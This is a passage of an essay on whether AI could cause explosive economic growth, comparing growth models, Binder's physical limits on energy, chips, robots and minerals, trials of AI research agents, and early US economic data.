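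In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15%. Faster research contributes little to this growth. Physical tasks still limit research, and the new ideas that AI brings raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues think this productivity figure is probably too low, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

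Nearly all the growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply, and most of the gain arrives after 2027. If the economy would have grown 2% in 2030 without AI, growth of 15% means that about two-fifths of the 32% gain arrives in that year. Automating cognitive work alone can't sustain this growth, because it raises output only up to a limit. In the earlier calculation for a third of costs and a σ of 0.5, that limit was 50% if workers stayed in their occupations, or 125% if they could all move. At the pace of 2030, and without extra capital, the economy would reach the first limit in about one more year and the second in about four and a half.

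Output rises during the transition, but cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher because demand rises for work that AI can't do. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

The model assumes that AI and human work are imperfect substitutes even within a single task, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, which makes growth slower than it might be. It therefore treats contracts reviewed by AI and contracts reviewed by lawyers as different products, so even a large supply of cheap AI reviews can't fully replace lawyers' reviews. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

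### Which assumption drives the gap

The table sets the models side by side.

| Model | σ between tasks | Speed of automation | Is research automated? | Fixed factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 0.3 | About 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Yes, along with production | None | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines like computers | 0.3 | About 4% a year at first | Yes, along with production | None | Nearly 10% growth by 2040; infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
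| *GATE*, default | About 0.6 | Very fast, set by investment in computing | Only through spending on chip and software research; TFP is constant | Optional | Above 20% growth with 30% of tasks automated; 23% in 2027 |
| *GATE*, three frictions | About 0.6 | Slower, because investors are cautious | As above | Optional | 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.5 | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Partly; physical tasks limit it | None, but capital is slow to expand | 15% growth by 2030 |
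| Acemoglu | Not used | About 5% of tasks in ten years | No | Not modelled | Under 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Not used | Larger inputs than Acemoglu's | No | Not modelled | About 0.7 points a year |

Automating research can't explain why the long-run models project such different growth. Jones and Tonetti automate research along with everything else and get the slowest growth, whereas *GATE* has no TFP growth and gets the fastest. Fixed factors can't explain the difference either, since Jones and Tonetti's slow projection doesn't include any.

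That leaves σ and the speed of automation. We can compare their effects using Jones and Tonetti's formula for how much labour's productivity rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. The table assumes that machines are plentiful, people can move freely, and nothing else raises output.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth with σ = 0.3 | Growth with σ = 0.5 | Growth with σ = 0.6 |
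|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 4.2% | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| 12% | 20% | 29% | 38% |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.6 less than doubles growth at any of these speeds. Raising the speed of automation from 1.7% to 12% a year makes growth about eight times as fast. For growth to reach 30%, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.3 and about 10% if it is 0.6. Both rates are several times as fast as any in Jones and Tonetti's historical data, so the speed of automation accounts for most of the gap between their slow projection and *GATE*.

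σ would matter much more if it were close to 1, as in the baseline of Davidson and colleagues. Within the range of 0.3 to 0.6, a disagreement about σ can't turn growth of 2.5% into growth of 30%.

None of the three models bases its speed of automation on direct measurements of how fast firms are automating tasks with AI. Jones and Tonetti use ChatGPT's reconstruction of the record of earlier machines. In *GATE*, the speed follows from a hypothetical investment plan, and Korinek and colleagues choose a different speed for each scenario.

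## Physical estimates: energy, chips, robots and land

Most of these simulations measure capital in dollars. But robots are made of metal, motors and chips, and the factories that build them need electricity, machine tools and land. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines had to supply all of these themselves. Binder trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

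### How long machines take to copy themselves

Suppose robot-run factories, together with the mines and power stations that supply them, can make a complete copy of themselves in a year. Their number doubles in about eight months rather than a year because the first new machines help build the rest. The doubling time is about 0.69 times the copying time. Growth of 30% a year therefore requires a copying time below 3.8 years, even if the machines only make more machines.

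Binder calculates the copying time from US input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity. He adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out, then assumes that robots and computers replace all workers. He otherwise keeps production methods as they were in 2017.

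The table converts his results into yearly growth. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth if factories keep their present hours | Growth if they run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computers cost money | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 67% | 101% |
| Equipment takes a month to install and buildings six | 57% | 80% |
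| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

The last row has values both above and below the 30% threshold. On these figures, full automation with no other technical progress is roughly enough for explosive growth.

Binder estimates physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. The number of machines could grow explosively even if people's preference for human services limited GDP growth.

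Robots cost little in this calculation compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000, so the body pays for itself in six weeks. If bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computation, growth with factories running their present hours would fall from 75% to 39%. If people also consumed half of output, growth would fall below 20%.

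In a 2025 Forethought study of an "industrial explosion", Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that fully automated industry would initially take about a year to double. Both estimates assume that AI can already do every physical job, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

### How much energy the economy could use

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. That is roughly 1.5 kilowatt-hours per dollar of output. Total energy use has recently grown by around 2% a year, while energy use per dollar has fallen by 1–2% a year.

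Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, 1% of which is about 1,200 terawatts. If energy use grew 30% a year along with output, it would reach 1,200 terawatts in just under 16 years. Falling energy use per dollar of output would delay this.

| Yearly fall in energy use per dollar | Growth in energy use | Years until 1,200 terawatts | Output by then (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 16 | 60 |
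| 2% | 27% | 17 | 84 |
| 10% | 17% | 26 | about 940 |

At the recent rate of improvement, efficiency gains would add only about one extra year. Much faster improvement would run into physical limits in heavy industry. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. If their energy use per tonne fell by 10% a year, they would reach the minimum in under seven years. After that, energy use per dollar could keep falling only if people shifted their spending toward things that need little material.

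Nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat. The physicist Tom Murphy has argued that this must eventually stop growth in energy use. According to Energy Central's version of the calculation, if energy use keeps rising tenfold every century, in 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the surface will be hot enough to boil water. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach that level in 35 years.

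The heat would become a serious problem much earlier. An extra 1,200 terawatts is 2.4 watts per square metre, which would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C on standard estimates of climate sensitivity. But this applies only to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the surface, such as nuclear power and fossil fuels. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so solar power is limited by the area available for panels. On Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times present energy use.

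These are ceilings on the size of the economy, not on its growth rate. An economy growing 3% a year would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 139 years, and one growing 30% a year would reach it in about 16. A ceiling ten times higher would allow only about nine more years of growth at 30%.

### How fast energy supply can grow

How fast an energy source can grow depends on how long it takes to repay the energy used to build it. Today's large solar installations take about a year. If solar power grew 30% a year, 26% of its output would go into building more of it. If all its output went into building more, it would double in about eight months.

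Binder also uses the input-output tables to calculate payback times, counting everything an industry needs to replace its own capital, including what its suppliers use. The payback time is about 18 days for steelmaking and 29 days for machine tools, but 19 months for solar electricity. Power is therefore the slowest essential industry in an economy that runs on solar panels. In an economy that runs on fossil fuels, no single industry explains the limit on how quickly the economy can copy itself. The slowest industry, oil and gas extraction, has a payback time of about six weeks, but the whole economy takes much longer to copy itself because it needs all the industries at once.

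Whether an automated economy can grow by 30% a year could depend on its energy source. With factories running day and night, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries reduces growth from 120% to 57% a year, even at the costs expected for 2030. This is a much larger reduction than in the third row of the earlier table. If people also consumed half of output, growth would be about 25%, or 22% after construction delays. Growth would be only slightly faster with nuclear power. Binder's solar case includes just four hours of battery storage, and he has since agreed, in reply to a reader, that this is not enough.

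Better technology could change this completely. Manufacturers build solar panels to last 25 years, and much of the material protects the panel. If the power supply doubled every few weeks, a panel would need to last only about a year. Binder describes a minimal system of thin panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines that would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Allowing for the factories that make it and for construction time, the system could double in 16 days.

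Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale. But even if the estimate is ten times too optimistic, the physics of solar power would still allow growth far above 30%.

Actual electricity supply is growing much more slowly. World consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, about a sixth of all energy use, and grew 3% that year, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Growth of 30% in 2025 would have required about 8,600 extra terawatt-hours, roughly ten times the actual increase. The IEA expects 3.8% growth in 2027.

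Solar electricity has grown much faster, doubling about every three years over the past decade. That is about 26% a year, close to the pace explosive growth would need. But solar supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity, so it adds less than three percentage points to the annual growth of total electricity supply.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for equipment and for permission to connect to the grid. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, storage and data centres, are waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. New rules and better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect soon. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and five for a gas turbine, and manufacturers are cautious about building new factories.

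These waits don't show how fast manufacturers could physically build turbines, so Binder leaves order backlogs out of his calculation and counts only the time it takes to make things. That is reasonable for a long-run growth rate, but it overestimates growth in the first few years, because a manufacturer who fears that demand won't last has good reason to let customers wait.

### Chips and data centres

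Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is growth of about 16% a year. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages that hold the projection down: grid connections, transmission lines, transformers, gas turbines, memory, and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit.

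The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that demand could exceed its projection after 2030 if investment relieves these shortages. The shortages are therefore obstacles to growth this decade but don't limit it permanently.

Epoch AI's figures imply much faster growth. Its *AI datacenter power* estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. The estimate multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. Its *AI energy use* finds that the chips' energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, if the computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, their electricity use will grow about 2.4-fold a year.

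At that rate, in about five and a half years AI chips would need as much electricity as the world uses now. Data centres would pass the IEA's projection for 2030 around the end of 2027, even if the chips ran at only half their rated power. Either the IEA's projection is far too low or the growth in chips will soon slow.

There are reasons to expect growth in AI companies' computing power to slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that leading companies have expanded their computing power faster than total chip production has grown, because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Once they have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as production does. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

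Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as typical for sites above a gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. Even so, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Power shortages have not yet stopped the largest projects, though they may be slowing growth in total capacity.

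The electricity that explosive growth would need for computing depends mostly on how much computation it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that a server with eight chips draws about 12 kilowatts and can do the thinking of 130 workers, which is about 92 watts per worker. At that rate, replacing the thinking of the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 330 gigawatts, a tenth of the world's present electricity use.

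This assumes that matching a brain takes 10^15 computations a second, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If it took 100 times as much computation, those workers would need ten times the world's electricity. Better software and chips would reduce the electricity needed, but the first few years of automation could look very different at the two ends of the range.

Chip production might be a tighter limit than electricity. One reader of Binder's work argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that extra production capacity can make up for long lead times. He added that he had not studied the question in detail, and that one of his broader industry categories could conceal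 a chip bottleneck.

The small share of capital is weak evidence, because the share of an input that is hard to replace can rise sharply once it runs short. Another reader suggested avoiding the problem by making more chips with older methods that don't need the most advanced lithography machines. That would work only if less efficient chips were good enough, and these chips would use more electricity.

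### Robots and factories

An automated economy would not start with the right machines, because the United States produces a lot of housing, retail space and consumer services but few machine tools. Binder's second instalment simulates the transition industry by industry, keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. In the simulation, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the key industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand.

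If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. That is growth of about 17% a year, then 35%, so energy supply would not grow explosively until several years after full automation.

Binder thinks energy use is probably the best single measure of the economy's size during this period. GDP could grow faster than energy use for a while if AI also did a lot of office work, which needs little steel or power.

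The size of the first investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into automated factories each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Compound growth makes up for a small start, provided the factories can run and reproduce without people.

Robot production would have to start almost from scratch. Factories installed roughly half a million industrial robots a year in the early 2020s, mostly arms fixed in one place, and that number grew little. In Binder's simulation, the number of general-purpose robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. He compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could make 5–15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Established kinds of robot have doubled their output in 10–16 months, so the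 simulated pace has some precedent, though for much simpler machines.

Construction time matters more as growth gets faster. Binder shows this with a one-industry economy that reinvests everything:

growth rate = (growth rate without delay) × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Beyond a certain point, shortening construction does more for growth than improving the machines. Suppose the number of machines would double in eight months if new machines started work immediately. A six-month construction delay raises the doubling time to about a year. If the machines were ten times as productive, their number would double in 25 days without the delay, but in about three months with it.

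Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month project ties up the average dollar for only about three months. Robots could speed up construction by working through the night, but concrete would still take time to set, and a new chip factory would still take time to reduce its share of faulty chips.

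Binder estimates that existing methods, adapted for robots, could double output every four to eight months. An economy without human workers wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs. It could also return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, because labour would be cheap. However, his main estimates with construction delays assume that permits take no time. This is far from present conditions, in which projects wait in a long queue for grid connections.

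In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that regulation would move the factories elsewhere rather than stop them, and that slow adoption would delay the explosion by only a few years. Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is, according to the post introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a Forethought podcast with Binder. That seems right, because input-output tables can show what a set of machines could produce, but not whether AI will learn to run them or whether governments will let it.

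### Land and minerals

Land is fixed in supply, but an automated economy could produce far more on it by building factories with more storeys and putting solar panels in deserts. The table uses Binder's figures for his minimal solar system and assumes that energy use grows 30% a year from 18 terawatts.

| Solar power supply | Share of land covered | Years to reach it | Materials needed in excess of known reserves |
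|---|---|---|---|
| 18 terawatts | 0.3% | – | None |
| 100 terawatts | 2% | 6.5 | Caesium, iodine |
| 1,000 terawatts | 17% | 15 | Also nickel, tin |
| 6,000 terawatts | 100% | 22 | Also copper, iron, lead |

Reserves include only deposits that companies can profitably mine today, so they grow when prices rise or mining improves. Some of the scarce materials also have other sources or substitutes. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks solar cells without caesium should be possible. Land would become a serious constraint before panels covered all of it, since people also need farms, homes and forests.

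The table counts only the materials in the power system. Copper could run short much earlier because the rest of the economy needs it too. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy ten times as large, built in the same way, would need more than 5 billion tonnes, close to geologists' estimate of the total in minable deposits. At 30% annual growth, the economy would reach that size in under nine years.

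Miners would have to dig up poorer ore on the way. Copper makes up about 0.5% of the ore they mine today. This would fall to about 0.15%, roughly tripling the capital needed per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Aluminium and iron ore are so plentiful that geology is unlikely to limit the supply of either, although smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce growth only from 120% a year to about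 116%.

Oil is harder to replace quickly. With present methods, building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, and at 30% annual growth the economy would reach that size in about five years. Manufacturers can make liquid fuel from coal or gas, or switch to electric machines, but both require new factories. Ian Morris warns that the resources we now use couldn't support 30 times as much output. He is right about oil and probably about copper, but his warning is much less convincing for iron, aluminium or sunlight.

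The final table compares the fastest growth so far with the claimed physical limits. "Within years" means the input could hold growth below 30% during the first decade of full automation.

| Input | Fastest growth so far | Claimed physical limit | When it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar: about 26% a year for a decade; all sources: 3% in 2025 | Doubling in about 16 days with minimal solar panels | Within years, through grids, turbines and transformers |
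| Heat from non-solar energy | Total energy use: about 2% a year recently | About 2°C of warming at 1,200 terawatts | At about 60 times present energy use |
| AI chips | Computing power up 3.3-fold a year | No reliable estimate | Within years, through packaging, memory and power |
| Robots | Output doubling in 10–16 months for established kinds | Doubling about once a year with the rest of the economy | Within years, because output starts near zero |
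| Factories and machinery | Large sites built in four to six months | Doubling in four to eight months with existing methods | Within years, because energy takes about four years to double at first |
| Land | Fixed | 6,000 terawatts of solar power | At up to 300 times present energy use |
| Oil | About 7% a year from 1950 to 1973 | Reserves mostly gone once the economy has quadrupled | Within years, unless other energy replaces it |
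| Copper | About 3% a year since 1900 | Minable deposits nearly gone at ten times present output | In about nine years, unless aluminium replaces it |
| Iron and aluminium | Not a limit on growth so far | Very large deposits | Only at far larger scale |

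## Trials of AI at research work, and economic data so far

Binder's estimates of physical growth assume that AI can already do every job. How soon AI could do every job depends largely on whether it can take over research. The most direct evidence on that comes from AI companies, which use their models to help build new ones.

### How much research agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors. In October 2026, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the figure was 23% in March. Over the same period, success at tasks of four to eight hours rose from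 13% to 35%.

Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

The time saved rises faster than the success rate. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task.

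| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 25% (inference code) | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 46% (October) | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% (checking training runs) | 1.1 hours | 62% |

In this example, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% more than quadruples the time saved. At success rates below 17%, using the agent would waste time.

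Some of the improvement at OpenAI may have come from the researchers, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October and they may have learned which ones to give the AI. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's earlier figures, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help, and that the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as before. This running time includes failed attempts and work nobody needed, so it can't be counted as the help of almost six colleagues. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power by then, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

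### Whether AI can choose what to research

If computing power for experiments limits AI research, choosing better projects would produce more progress from the same chips. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether AI can judge which projects are worth starting. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% by chance.

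A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether the projects would succeed, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points when it correctly disagreed with them.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

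Agents also fall short on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### How much faster people work with AI

METR has measured AI's effect on developers' speed in randomised trials that allow AI for some tasks and not for others. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A larger trial, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

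METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because people who rely on AI avoided the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he left out work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

A trial can miss a large speedup from AI if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, making the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial will show no effect.

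The newest trial avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The trial compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It was also a pilot with one task, and progress on that task was unusually easy to measure.

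Working faster is different from getting more valuable work done. METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. The developer in the example might not have thought the 20-hour task worth doing without AI, in which case the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR doubts the true increase is that large.

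When OpenAI asked 101 people a related question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If that is an even trade, agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. These are opinions, and METR's first trial showed that people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also be easier to speed up than other progress.

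The amount of code a company writes is less informative. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that faster coding has a limited effect if the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding would at most double the useful code they write. To write more than that, they would have to try more ideas of lower quality or write code nobody needs.

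### What would measure the automation share

OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over to agents, so it is not enough to calculate the automation share f that the growth models need. Suppose tasks of two to four hours take up 30% of researchers' time, and researchers hand half of them to agents. If agents finish 46% of those, they do only about 7% of the research. Any shorter or longer tasks that agents finish would add to this total.

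Anthropic has published a measure closer to f, an index that weights tasks by the human working time they take. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. If people still do a fifth of the work on those tasks, f is about 21%. The index warrants caution because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

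Even taken at face value, 26% is far too little for software research to speed itself up. If the returns to software research are 1, it contributes 0.26 to the quantity that must exceed 1 in Davidson and colleagues' condition. To meet the condition, AI would also have to do just over 11% of the work in each of the other three sectors (goods production, hardware research and general research). That threshold assumes that σ is exactly 1. With σ below 1, no fixed share would be enough.

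Most evidence about general research concerns how scientists use chatbots. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the output. Of those surveyed, 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the messages suggest that AI was helping with parts of the work, and they contain little about laboratory work that scientists do without it.

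A better measure of f would start from a random sample of the tasks researchers did before they had agents, weighted by the cost of the time each took. Evaluators could have agents attempt the whole sample every year, and count a task as automated if agents did it as well as a person for less money, including the cost of checking. The sample would have to include projects lasting months and keep the same tasks every year, so that a change in what researchers delegate wouldn't be mistaken for progress. A second sample, of current work, would show which tasks are becoming the weak links.

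### The investment boom and US growth

AI's effect on the US economy is easiest to see in investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is a larger share of GDP than telecoms investment reached in the boom of the late 1990s.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data-centre spending. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. About three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom made people richer and led them to spend more. Including this consumer spending brings the total effect to 0.6%.

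These are increases in the level of GDP since mid-2024, so even the larger one amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The economy grew about 2% in 2025. If spending on data centres kept rising by half a percent of GDP every year, GDP would be 0.7% higher by the end of 2028 in Furman's model.

The simulation covers only the demand for goods and workers. It leaves out any effect the data centres might have on productivity, which is what matters for explosive growth. It also understates the effect on world output, which the 30% threshold refers to, because world output includes the chips that the United States imports. But the extra imports are worth about 0.3% of world output, so they would add very little to world growth even if making them displaced nothing else.

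The AI boom has not brought a general rise in investment. Many models of explosive growth require people to invest 40% of output or more. US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, offsetting about half of the extra data-centre spending. The boom may have caused some of this fall. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates, which discourages other kinds of building.

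An industrial explosion would need many more factories and power stations. Over the past year, spending on factory construction fell 22% after adjusting for costs, and spending on power rose only 6%. Part of the factory decline was predictable, because government subsidies had earlier encouraged a boom in chip and battery plants. But AI investment is currently producing data centres rather than machines that make more machines.

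Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth. US productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. They find small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers. Furman sees faint signs of a small productivity gain.

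Low use of AI is one explanation. Adoption is growing quickly, but Carollo and colleagues find that most firms don't use AI intensively or at all. If people used AI for a fifth of all work and it saved a tenth of their time on that work, productivity would rise about 2%, or 0.7 percentage points a year over three years. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. Explosive growth would be visible despite this variation, but a gain of this size could easily go unnoticed.

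### What prices reveal about scarcity

Memory chips are the clearest current case of a high price caused by scarcity. Carollo and colleagues find that chip prices have surged because demand from data centres exceeds what factories can supply. Price increases for AI-related goods have been large enough to raise overall US inflation.

Electricity is scarce in some places. PJM, which runs the largest US power grid, holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26 and $329 for 2026–27. Data centres were a major cause, though power stations had also closed and PJM had changed its rules. The 2026–27 price hit PJM's cap, so it may understate how scarce capacity was.

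Waiting times are better evidence than prices of how scarce grid equipment is. The IEA reports that buyers wait years for a transformer or a gas turbine, so the price is too low to balance supply and demand. Some buyers would pay more for faster delivery, and the listed price doesn't include what the delay costs them.

The pay of leading AI researchers suggests that they are scarce too. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such an offer makes sense only if a few people can greatly improve the return on a company's chips. OpenAI's median researcher now uses agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If companies keep paying more for researchers while spending this much on agents, the two are probably complements for now, though researchers' pay would fall once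 agents could replace them.

Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, though they should be falling if AI has made software much cheaper to produce. New AI features may explain part of the increase, since companies can charge more for a better product. Companies may also be keeping the savings as profit, or the savings may still be small.

Computing provides the longest record of what happens when an input becomes abundant. Its share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. Jones reads this as evidence of weak links, where scarce inputs, such as talented people, earn the high returns.

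The size of the fall in computers' share is less clear evidence than its direction. Suppose the relative price of computing fell a hundredfold over this period and computers gained no new uses. With a σ of 0.5, their share would have dropped to 0.4%. On the same assumptions, the actual fall to 3.0% implies a σ of about 0.92, close to the point where weak links stop mattering. More likely, computers also took over new tasks, which kept their share up. The falling share therefore fits either a low σ with rapid automation or a σ just below 1 with little automation.

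### Why today's prices can't identify the limit on explosive growth

Memory is expensive because demand for one product has grown faster than factories can expand. New factories should bring the price down within a few years. An economy growing 30% a year would need more of almost everything at once, including inputs that are cheap today because demand for them grows slowly.

Suppose an input now accounts for 1% of costs, and its supply grows 5% a year while the supply of every other input grows 30%. After ten years, its share of costs would be about 8% if σ is 0.5, but 98% if σ is 0.2. In the second case, an input that hardly anyone worries about today would become almost the only limit on output. Nobody could predict this from its present price, because that price depends on how much of the input people want now.

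High prices can also mislead. Researchers would no longer be a constraint if AI could do all their work, however much companies pay them today. Prices are more useful when tracked as growth speeds up. For example, if electricity's share of spending rose steadily while data centres multiplied, that would be evidence of a low σ between electricity and other inputs, and would give some warning before electricity limited the whole economy.

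### Whether the benefits are only late

Carollo and colleagues expect AI to eventually bring large and lasting productivity gains, and say growth may pick up over the next several years as companies finish data centres and learn to use the technology. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. The economist Timothy Taylor, writing on his blog Conversable Economist (2026), expects AI's effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two.

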